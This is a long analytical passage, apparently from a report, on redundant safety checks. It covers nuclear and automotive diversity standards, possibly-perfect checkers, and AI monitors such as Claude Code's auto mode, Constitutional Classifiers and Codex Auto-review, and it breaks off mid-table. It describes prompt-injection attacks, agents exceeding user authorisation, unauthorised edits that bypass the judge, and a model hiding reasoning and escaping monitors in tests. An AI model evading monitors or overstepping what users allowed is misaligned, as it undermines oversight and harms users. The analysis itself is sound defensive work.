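The procedure shows where diversity is missing but not how much is enough. The NRC study tries to answer that question by scoring combinations of 25 specific options. These are grouped into seven types of diversity and ranked within each type from most to least effective. For manufacturers, the best option is different makers with fundamentally different designs, followed by one maker with different designs, then two makers with the same design.

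The study gives each type a weight based on how often designers used it in 15 sets of plans and guidelines, mostly from nuclear plants and industry. The weight is usually

number of uses / (15 × number of options a designer could combine).

The weight for signals (what the systems measure) is 39 ÷ (15 × 3), or 0.867, and the weight for manufacturers is 15 ÷ (15 × 4), or 0.25. An option earns points equal to its type's weight times its own weight within that type, times 100.

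| Type of diversity | Best option | Weight of type | Points for best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Different technologies, such as analogue and digital | 1.000 | 50 |
| Signal | Different quantities, measured through different physical effects | 0.867 | 43 |
| Function | Different physical mechanisms for making the plant safe | 0.600 | 30 |
| Logic | Different algorithms and program structure | 0.733 | 29 |
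| Life cycle | Different companies designing the systems | 0.683 | 27 |
| Processing equipment | Different processor architectures | 0.644 | 26 |
| Manufacturer | Different makers with fundamentally different designs | 0.250 | 10 |

Buying the same design from two manufacturers earns only 5 points, while the 15 sets average 271 points in total. So the scores also favour differences in method and information over differences in manufacturer. However, the four manufacturer options are largely alternatives to each other, so designers could seldom use them all, which lowers the weight given to manufacturer differences.

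A more serious problem is that the weights measure how often engineers choose each type of diversity. The study assumes that they choose a type more often when it works better, but they may choose it because it is cheap or because an earlier plant had it. The study states that nobody could yet measure how much diversity reduces joint failures, or prove that it makes two systems independent, so it relies on engineering judgement and established practice. The NRC cites the study in *Branch Technical Position 7-19*, its guidance for reviewers, revised in 2024. The scores are a reasonable way to compare designs for nuclear plants, but an AI operator can't use them to calculate a joint miss rate.

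### Industry, cars and the AI Act

An annex to Part 6 of IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has a checklist for estimating the beta factor, which is the share of failures with a common cause. Engineers score a system on criteria such as physical separation, diversity, staff training and protection from heat or damp, and the total determines the beta factor. The basic values range from 0.5% to 5% for logic units and from 1% to 10% for sensors and the devices that carry out commands.

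These values are for hardware failures, and using them for model judges would be a serious mistake. In Yang's test, Claude Haiku and Claude Opus shared 29 of their 59 misses. Producing that many joint misses would require a beta factor of about 46%, well over four times the highest value in the annex. Physical separation and better cooling would improve two judges' score on such a checklist without changing what they find difficult.

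ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, distinguishes two kinds of dependent failure. In a common-cause failure, one event or fault disables both components. In a cascading failure, one component's failure causes the other to fail. Engineers must rule out both kinds to show that two components are independent, so they examine shared resources, shared inputs, identical parts and common development methods. Carmakers have a commercial reason to show independence, because they can divide a strict safety requirement between two less rigorously developed components only if those components are sufficiently independent.

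Cascading failures are easy to overlook in AI products. If the pharmacy's assistant malfunctions and produces an extremely long reply, its output check may run out of time and, if it fails open, let the reply through. This can happen even if the two systems don't share a model or a server. Limiting the length of replies before they reach the check would prevent it.

The European Union's AI Act is much less specific. Article 15(4) requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans", but the article does not define redundancy or state how independent a backup must be. Two identical copies of a model are redundant in the ordinary engineering sense, so a backup could fit the wording and still fail on the same cases as the primary system.

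### Checkers that may have no faults

An engineer can try to build a monitor with no faults instead of looking for one with different faults. The Space Shuttle's backup flight software was a step in this direction. As the NRC study describes, four computers ran the main software, which IBM wrote. NASA hired other companies to write a backup for a fifth computer, with its own requirements and a different type of operating system. The backup's programmers could not reuse any of the main code. They kept the backup simple, with fewer functions, and tested it exhaustively. It still used the same programming language and model of computer as the main system.

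Lui Sha's Simplex architecture, described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), applies this idea to control systems. A complex controller normally runs the machine, while a simple, thoroughly verified controller stands by. A decision module switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could not recover. Engineers call the broader approach runtime assurance.

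Suppose a learned controller drives a vehicle towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and the simple controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is 20² ÷ (2 × 5), or 40 metres. If the module checks the distance every tenth of a second, the vehicle can travel another 2 metres between checks. The module must therefore switch to the simple controller by the time the wall is 42 metres away, plus a margin for measurement error and any acceleration. This check requires only the speed, the distance and a few lines of arithmetic, whatever the reason for the learned controller's mistake.

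Littlewood and Rushby (2012) show why such a simple checker can avoid the problem of shared difficult cases, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*. They replace the checker's failure rate with the probability that it contains any fault that could ever make it fail. If this probability is q, and the primary system fails on a share p of cases, then

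P(both fail) ≤ p × q.

The probability that both systems fail on a case is at most the probability that the primary system fails multiplied by the probability that the checker has a fault. The two can be multiplied even if the same cases are hard for both systems, because whether the checker has a fault is settled before the case arrives. A difficult case can make a faulty checker more likely to fail, but it can't create a fault. The true probability may be lower than the product, which assumes that a faulty checker fails every time the primary system does.

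Suppose the primary system fails on 0.001 of cases, and the checker has a 0.01 probability of being faulty. The probability of a joint failure is then at most 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000. A checker known to fail on 1% of cases does not give the same protection, because that 1% could include every case on which the primary system fails, leaving the joint failure rate at 0.001.

The limit describes what to expect before anyone knows whether the checker is faulty. There is a 99% chance that the checker is perfect and no joint failures occur, and a 1% chance that it is faulty, in which case joint failures could be as frequent as one in 1,000. Running the system longer does not average out these two possibilities, because the operator has only one checker.

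The weak point of the argument is how p and q are estimated. If the engineers have misunderstood what the system needs to do, the primary system may fail more often and the checker is also more likely to be faulty, so multiplying separate estimates of p and q gives too low a figure. Littlewood and Rushby suggest adding some probability to the result to allow for such shared misunderstandings. If that probability is 0.0001 and the engineers assume that both systems always fail in that case, the total rises to about 0.00011. Most of this risk comes from the possible misunderstanding, so further testing of the checker's code would hardly reduce the total.

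### Why a learned classifier doesn't qualify

A classifier with a miss rate of 1% is certain to be faulty, so its q is 1. The limit is then 0.001 × 1, which is no better than the primary system alone. More training may lower the miss rate, but it doesn't lower the limit until there is a realistic chance that the classifier never misses anything. The National Academies conclude that learned systems for perceiving the world will never be perfect.

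In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that engineers cannot establish high confidence in learned components because their internal workings are too opaque. They recommend surrounding such components with simpler guards. A guard may use machine learning if another guard checks it, as long as the chain ends in conventional software that engineers can verify.

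Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this is hard when a guard has to perceive its surroundings. The arithmetic for stopping before a wall is simple, but a camera system may have to find the wall first. If it misses the wall, the guard will calculate correctly from the wrong distance. An independent radar could help because it measures distance by a different physical method, although interpreting its signals may also need machine learning.

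A checker has a realistic chance of being faultless only if someone can state exactly what it should block, in terms of things it can observe reliably. Short, readable code is not enough. The individual patterns in Yang's rule layer are simple, but together they have to detect harmful commands that people can write in countless ways.

The pharmacy can do this for some of its risks. If the assistant places orders, a short program can reject any order that has more than two packs of paracetamol or lacks a pharmacist's valid approval. Engineers could test every relevant combination of quantity and approval. They can't test every piece of free-form advice the assistant might give about a feverish baby. The pharmacy could restrict the assistant to a list of approved replies and check each reply against the list, but the assistant could then answer fewer questions.

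### What a table of failure modes can show

Shared causes of failure also matter for the training methods meant to make the primary system safe. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compare seven such methods to see which weaknesses they share.

Three of the seven techniques train a model on feedback from people, from another AI system or from a supervisor weaker than the model. In a fourth, called debate, two models argue before a human judge. Representation engineering adjusts a model's internal activity. In iterated amplification, people break tasks into steps that weaker AI systems can do. The last, Scientist AI, is a proposed model that explains and predicts without pursuing goals.

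Dung and Mai considered seven conditions that might make these techniques fail, and judged by argument whether each technique was vulnerable.

| Condition | Vulnerable techniques, of 7 | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | 6 | 0 |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 | 1 |
| The model learns early to pretend that it shares human goals | 4 | 0 |
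| Training on a narrow bad task causes bad behaviour more widely | 4 | 0 |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | 4 | 0 |
| AI systems collude with each other | 3 | 1 |
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety | 2 | 1 |

Training on AI feedback and training by a weaker supervisor are vulnerable to the same six conditions, and training on human feedback is vulnerable to five of those six. All three techniques fit into the standard way of training language models, which makes them easy to adopt but also gives them many of the same weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering share only one definite vulnerability, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them.

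Some of the paper's judgements are inconsistent. The table marks iterated amplification as not prone to early deception or collusion, but the text describes it as possibly prone to both. Counting both would raise its vulnerabilities from two to four, and it would no longer be among the techniques with the fewest. Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory and expect later evidence to change it.

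The larger problem is that the table contains no probabilities. Suppose two techniques fail only under a condition that arises in 10% of deployments, and that they fail independently of each other when it does. If each fails 90% of the time under that condition, both fail in 8.1% of deployments. If each fails 5% of the time, both fail in 0.025%. The table entries would be the same in both cases, although joint failures are 324 times as common in the first. In each case, joint failures are ten times as common as the product of the overall failure rates, because the condition arises in one deployment in ten.

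Two techniques with no listed weakness in common are not necessarily independent either, since they may share one that is missing from the list. An intelligent opponent could also cause two unrelated failures at once. The table supports the claim that several popular training techniques share weaknesses, but it does not support an estimate of how often they will fail together. It does not cover backup monitors, because Dung and Mai deliberately left monitoring out.

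A similar table would still help an operator decide what to test. The pharmacy could list which monitors might share each cause of failure, such as a gap in the policy or a dose that depends on an earlier message. It could then write a few hundred harmful replies for each cause and count how many get past every monitor.

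## How do deployed AI products arrange a second check?

The companies that have published the most about second checks in their AI products build both the primary system and its backup monitor. Their arrangements differ in what the monitor reads, how it decides and what happens after it blocks something.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands and changes files on a programmer's computer. By default it asked users to approve these steps, but they approved 93% of the requests and tended to stop reading them closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes an alternative, called auto mode, in which a model makes these decisions.

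According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August, partly because it had stopped more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did. From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan (*Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, 2026).

### Which actions reach the judge

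Claude Code runs an action without a check if the tool can only read or search, or if the user has written a rule that allows the action. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder unchecked. Programmers usually keep a project under version control, which stores earlier versions, so they can review and undo these edits. What Anthropic calls the transcript classifier checks everything else, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes outside the project folder.

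The transcript classifier is a model judge, despite its name. In March it was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a written prompt. Part of the prompt is fixed and explains how to work out what an action would really do and whether the user authorised it. Users can edit the rest, which lists the servers and accounts to trust, the actions to block and the exceptions. The twenty or so default block rules cover actions such as mass deletion, switching off logs and changing shared systems without review.

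Under auto mode's prompt, anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, so auto mode would block the deletion.

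Some users had written rules that allowed any Python program to run. Auto mode suspends such broad rules because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the judge. Anthropic concedes that its list of rules to suspend is bound to be incomplete.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system involves the user. If no user is present, the program stops instead.

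### What the judge reads

The judge reads the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run. Anthropic removes the agent's prose, because a persuasive explanation could lead the judge to a bad decision. It also removes the results that tools return, such as the text of a web page, because an attacker could plant instructions in them.

Anthropic also tested the judge with other combinations of inputs. It did worse on a set of real overreaching actions when it also read the agent's prose and the tool results. When it read only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had clearly asked for.

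Auto mode's best protection against shared failure is that its judge doesn't read the agent's explanations. He and Yu's database agent, for example, misread a folder name and decided to delete the only usable backups. Auto mode's judge would read only the delete command and the user's request to free some disk space, without the agent's mistaken explanation.

The missing information also makes some actions harder to judge. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the judge can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. By August, Anthropic had started giving the judge some facts separately, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would destroy unsaved work.

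A separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they seem to contain planted instructions. Anthropic argues that the probe and the judge protect better together than either does alone, because text that misleads the agent never reaches the judge. That is a good reason to expect fewer cases to get past both, but Anthropic did not publish how many did.

### The second stage clears false alarms

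The judge works in two stages. It first gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to block, without reasoning and under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is to block, the same model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before it decides.

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
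| 52 real overreaching actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An action is blocked only if both stages flag it. As with two monitors that must agree, this reduces false alarms but increases misses. The first stage caught 93.4% of the overreaching actions, but the second stage let through about one in nine of those, along with about one in 25 of the leaks that the first stage had caught. The second stage also cleared about 95% of the false alarms, reducing them from 850 to 40 per 10,000 calls.

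The second stage makes auto mode tolerable to use, but it is not a backup against the first stage's misses because it never receives them.

The 17% is the most informative of these figures because it comes from mistakes the primary system made in real work. But 17% of 52 actions is only about nine, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 actions are also limited to those that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, and the judge may be worse at catching overreach that nobody noticed.

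In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the judge treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history. The agent had presumably made the same mistake. Anthropic has since put data leaks into a category that the judge should never approve, whatever the user has said.

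The agent and the judge are both Claude models. If a user chose Sonnet 4.6 as the agent while the judge was also running on it, the model checked its own work. It is reasonable to worry about this, because Yang found that pairs of Claude judges missed many more of the same cases than they would have if their errors were independent.

The judge misses the agent's own overreach about three times as often as it misses the synthetic leaks (17 ÷ 5.7). By Ghanem's measure, this would suggest shared weaknesses, but overreach and data leaks are different kinds of harm, and overreach may be harder to spot. A fairer test would give the judge equally ambiguous actions from another company's agent.

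### Apollo Research's retest

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode in a two-week pilot with Anthropic. It inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and held back another set. Anthropic then strengthened the judge, mainly by giving it more information about the repository and its data.

On the set withheld from Anthropic, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the withheld set also started at 12%, its miss rate would have fallen to about 8% (half of 12%, plus 2% of the other 88%), so the improvement extended to attacks Anthropic had not studied.

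Apollo ran the tests, but the figures come from Anthropic's account of them. Anthropic warns that the 7% does not apply to ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The result suggests that better information can improve a monitor without changing its base model, but nobody reported how much a different base model would have added.

### Actions that never reach the judge

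An independent test produced much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. They varied how vague each request was, how many targets it covered and how much damage a mistake could do. The permitted targets sat next to forbidden ones with similar names. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel a stale job for ticket 4812 when the same queue held jobs for other tickets.

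The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode let 115 of them through.

| Route | Unauthorised actions | Let through | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the judge | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| File edits in the project folder, not sent to the judge | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

Claude Code never sent 51 of the 142 unauthorised actions (36%) to the judge, so even a perfect judge would have missed them. The simulated services kept their records in files inside the project folder, and when the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited those files directly. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was not trying to avoid the check and was using the tool it had. Sending every edit to the judge would fix this but slow down routine programming.

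The judge also did badly on the actions it received. Overall, it blocked unauthorised actions about as often as authorised ones (27 of 91, or 30%, compared with 22 of 69, or 32%). Results varied by task, however. When the task was cancelling jobs, auto mode blocked 15 of 32 unauthorised actions but only 6 of 57 authorised ones, including file edits.

With auto mode on, the agent safely completed 42 of the 128 tasks, compared with 38 when nothing checked it. It safely completed five more tasks that involved restarting services, but one fewer among the rest. Auto mode blocked only one unauthorised restart, so some of the five-task gain may be due to chance.

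Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests, so their 81% miss rate doesn't show how often auto mode misses dangerous actions in ordinary use. They say the figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%. In many real projects, editing a local file wouldn't cancel a job on a server. Claude Opus classified the actions, although a person who checked 50 of them agreed on 44. The agent was Sonnet 4.6, the same model as the judge, and the test took place before Anthropic's August improvements. These limitations don't affect the point about routing, which is that a miss rate measured on the actions a monitor receives doesn't count the harmful actions that bypass it.

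### Handing over to a weaker model

Auto mode is mainly meant to catch agents that go too far while trying to help. Anthropic uses separate safety classifiers to catch users who ask for dangerous help. *Refusals and fallback* lists the models that have them: Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The classifiers cover cyber attacks, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, requests for the model's private reasoning, and other breaches of Anthropic's usage policy.

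When a classifier declines a request, another Claude model can often answer it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, flagged cyber requests to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 go to the older Opus 4.8, and flagged biology requests to Opus 5.5 go to Opus 5. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's private reasoning outright.

A weaker model makes sense as a fallback because it can do less with a dangerous request, even if its judgement is no better. Opus 4.8 also has its own safeguards. But the fallback answers only requests that a classifier has flagged, so it can't make up for the classifier's misses. It does make false alarms less disruptive, because a biologist with a legitimate question gets a weaker answer instead of none. This makes a strict threshold easier to tolerate.

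In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the less capable model until the user switches back, so the weaker answers may continue for some time. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger the switch even if the user's question is harmless.

Developers who use the models through the API (the interface for other companies' software) have to turn on the fallback. If the fallback model is overloaded, the refusal stands, so this step fails closed.

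Neither page gives a miss rate or a false alarm rate, but Anthropic's pricing suggests that false alarms are more common in the cyber category than in some others. Anthropic charges for refusals that arrive before any output only in categories where it measures few false alarms: biology, competing models and private reasoning. It doesn't charge for such refusals in the cyber category.

### A probe inside the model

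Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) presented a system trained on synthetic examples based on a written set of rules, or constitution. One classifier checked the user's question and another checked the model's answer. On 5,000 real conversations, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Both classifiers could miss exchanges that look harmless when the question or the answer is read alone, such as the pharmacy assistant's advice to give the baby half of her brother's dose. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore used classifiers that read the answer together with the question.

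They also added a linear probe. As a language model writes, it computes many internal numbers, called activations, for each piece of text. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds the results to get a score for how harmful the exchange looks. This takes almost no extra computation because the model has already produced the activations.

In the final system, which Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

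final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Suppose the system blocks any exchange with a final score above zero. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 0.65 and the system blocks the exchange. If the classifier instead gives −3, the final score is −0.25 and the exchange goes through. Neither monitor's score settles the outcome by itself, because a strong score from one can outweigh a weaker opposing score from the other.

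Cunningham and colleagues compared the monitors' scores on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to obtain harmful information. The Haiku classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's than with those of a second, smaller classifier. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. These results support the idea that monitors that use different methods share fewer failures, even when one company builds both and trains them on similar data. However, the correlation doesn't measure how often two monitors miss the same attack, and the researchers chose the best weights for each pair using the same exchanges they used to compare the pairs.

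The probe may be less independent of the primary system than of the classifier, because it reuses the protected model's internal representations. The National Academies warned of this weakness in such monitors. The classifier reads the text directly and might catch a dangerous request that the probe scores too low, but only if the score is still high enough to pass the request to the classifier.

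Anthropic's comparison of four designs gives these results.

| Design | Added computing (first design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per million test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
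| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The final system's clearest improvement is its lower cost. The paper compares its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but in Anthropic's newer measurements the older type of design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and two of the other designs refused less than the final one. Safety probably improved too, but this is uncertain because testers found only one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. With a single finding, the true rate could be as high as 28 per million, which is above the rate for the oldest design. Anthropic made all of these measurements itself.

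### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands, but can't use the network by default. It must request approval for anything else. When Auto-review is on, a second Codex agent decides whether to approve the request, instead of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the reviewer's workload with 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

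The sandbox enforces its limits whatever the agent writes, so an argument that would mislead the reviewer model doesn't affect it. OpenAI says that in its own offices it adds network rules that allow expected destinations, block unwanted ones and require approval for unfamiliar ones. But actions inside the sandbox never go to the reviewer, and they can still do harm, for instance by ruining files the agent is allowed to edit.

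OpenAI's reviewer gets more information than Claude Code's judge. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and its commands and their results, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also look things up, although it rarely does. It can therefore check where a job number came from, which Claude Code's judge can't do. But it also reads the agent's account of events and any misleading text the agent has read. OpenAI's testers found cases in which the reviewer wrongly approved a command.

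In April, the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the agent it checked was also an OpenAI model. OpenAI announced in its release notes (2026) that it would remove GPT-5.4 from Codex on 31 August for users signed in with ChatGPT, so the reviewer may well have moved to a newer model. Companies can change parts of the policy the reviewer follows.

Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions, a miss rate of 9.7%, and 99.3% of synthetic cases in three categories of attack with planted instructions, a miss rate of 0.7%. With all attack categories included, the miss rate for attacks rises to 9.8%, though they consider most of the additional misses too minor to matter. OpenAI's 9.7% and Anthropic's 17% can't be used to tell which monitor is better, because OpenAI tested on synthetic mistakes and Anthropic on real ones.

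The reviewer also approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved, which implies a false alarm rate of 0.9% if the users were right. If a user carelessly approved a dangerous request and the reviewer denied it, the denial would count as a false alarm.

Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to compare the two products. The test consisted of 72 scenarios with planted instructions, each run ten times. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent, 137 of the 720 attacks succeeded when Codex had full access to the computer, and 42 succeeded when Auto-review was on. If the runs were otherwise alike, about three in ten of the attacks that misled the agent also got past Auto-review.

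That is far worse than OpenAI's 0.7%, but the attacks were different and the setup lacked OpenAI's browser safeguards. Some harmful actions may also never have reached the reviewer. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, only 0.09% had succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop.

### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

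Neither coding monitor reads the agent's private reasoning, but OpenAI's monitors for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, do. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and stop what they flag. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may then get to review the action. On other surfaces, such as the API, the task stops.

The primary system's reasoning can reveal a harmful plan while each action still looks innocent. But the system writes that reasoning itself, so a monitor that reads it depends on how much the system discloses. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information, and that it sometimes escaped OpenAI's monitors in tests that instructed it to. Anthropic argues that monitoring reasoning and actions is complementary, since a model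 that hides its reasons still has to act. A product that used both would have two monitors relying on different evidence.

OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. OpenAI takes this as a sign of better behaviour, and other tests support that view. But if the flags came from monitors that read the models' reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra reveals less in its reasoning.

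OpenAI uses a different set of monitors to guard against people who want to use Astra for cyber attacks. The model itself refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in OpenAI's tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI backs up these refusals with safety classifiers, some of which read the model's activations, and later reviews suspicious accounts. The classifiers' added protection depends on how many of the remaining 8.5% of requests they catch. Neither OpenAI document gives that figure, or any miss rate for the monitors that look for unauthorised behaviour.

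### The four arrangements compared

In all four arrangements, the same company makes the monitor and the primary system. The companies have varied the method and information much more than the source of the model, which fits the evidence that differences in method and information matter more. But a mistaken company policy or similar training data can still cause both systems to fail together. Every miss rate in the table is the company's own figure.

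| | Claude Code auto mode | Safety classifiers on Claude models | Codex Auto-review | Astra misbehaviour monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Allow rules, then a model judge in two stages | Trained classifiers; the 2026 design adds a probe | Sandbox, then a model judge | Set of classifiers |
| Information seen | User's messages, commands, some facts about the repository | Everything the model reads, and its answers | User's messages, agent's updates, commands and results | Model's reasoning and actions |
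| Base model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5 and the protected model's activations, in the 2026 design | GPT-5.4 Thinking in April 2026 | Not stated in the two launch documents |
| Policy | Anthropic's, with parts users can edit | Anthropic's | OpenAI's, with parts customers can edit | OpenAI's |
| Maker of monitor and primary | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Fallback | Safer route, then the user | Another Claude model, or a refusal | Safer route, then the user | User review, or the task stops |
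| Miss rate | 17% of real overreach, 5.7% of synthetic leaks | None given for current models | 9.7% of synthetic overreach, 0.7% of selected planted-instruction attacks | None given |

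## Can a human reviewer be the backup?

A person can be a useful backup, but only while they pay attention and judge for themselves. People are in principle well suited to the job because they share no weights (the numbers a model learns in training) with the primary system and can find out things that no monitor has access to. Claude Code and Codex both turn to the user when their automatic checks leave the agent with no safe way forward. But a person can come to depend on the machine. They may see its verdict before forming their own, trust it because it is usually right, or get tired of reading requests that are nearly always harmless.

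### One dangerous command each

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic measured how well people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Auto mode's judge assessed the same commands.

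The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the judge blocked 937 (89.0%). The judge blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked six that the judge allowed. These counts are enough to fill in a two-by-two table like the ones for Yang's monitors. The table and the calculations based on it are this report's, derived from Anthropic's counts by simple arithmetic.

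| | Judge blocks | Judge allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocks | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approves | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that the judge caught (137 of 937), but only 5.2% of those it missed (6 of 116). If either could block a command, together they would stop 943 of the 1,053, raising the catch rate from the judge's 89.0% to 89.6%.

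If the testers and the judge had missed commands independently, the testers would have blocked about 16 of the judge's 116 misses instead of six. The correlation φ is only 0.09, but with such different miss rates it could not have exceeded 0.14. The testers never saw the judge's verdicts, so they can't have copied them. Some commands probably looked more innocent than others to both the testers and the judge, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The size of the effect is uncertain because it is based on the six commands the testers blocked. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands it used, and if the judge's misses came from only one or two of them, the table may mostly show how people react to those.

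The testers added so little mainly because they approved almost everything. Shared misses mattered less, since the pair would have caught only 90.5% of the commands even if their misses had been independent.

### Why people click "approve"

Anthropic found that the testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The judge's block rate did not change with the length of the session.

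In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Even a careful reviewer could approve this many, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they read plans more critically. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have at some point switched off the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

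The 13.6% figure warrants caution. Anthropic ran the study and sells the product that did well in it. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose from a bad command and less chance of noticing that it would delete something valuable. A programmer on a real project might do better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and the bad commands were meant to be easy to spot.

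Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose the mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who returns to manual approval when the agent works on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if the people checking them are no worse than the judge.

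The judge is still not enough by itself. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that auto mode would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

### Two radiologists and a program

Breast screening gives a better idea of what careful reviewers can do. The reviewers are doctors, they are responsible for the result, and many of the cancers they miss are discovered when a woman develops symptoms. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes how many programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently, with a consensus meeting or arbitration where necessary. According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, European guidelines recommend double reading to catch more cancers, but several countries have too few radiologists to sustain it.

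The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether a program could take over some of this work. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the program scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also see the program's findings.

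*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main result, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the figures for cancers found at screening and reports a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload.

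| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
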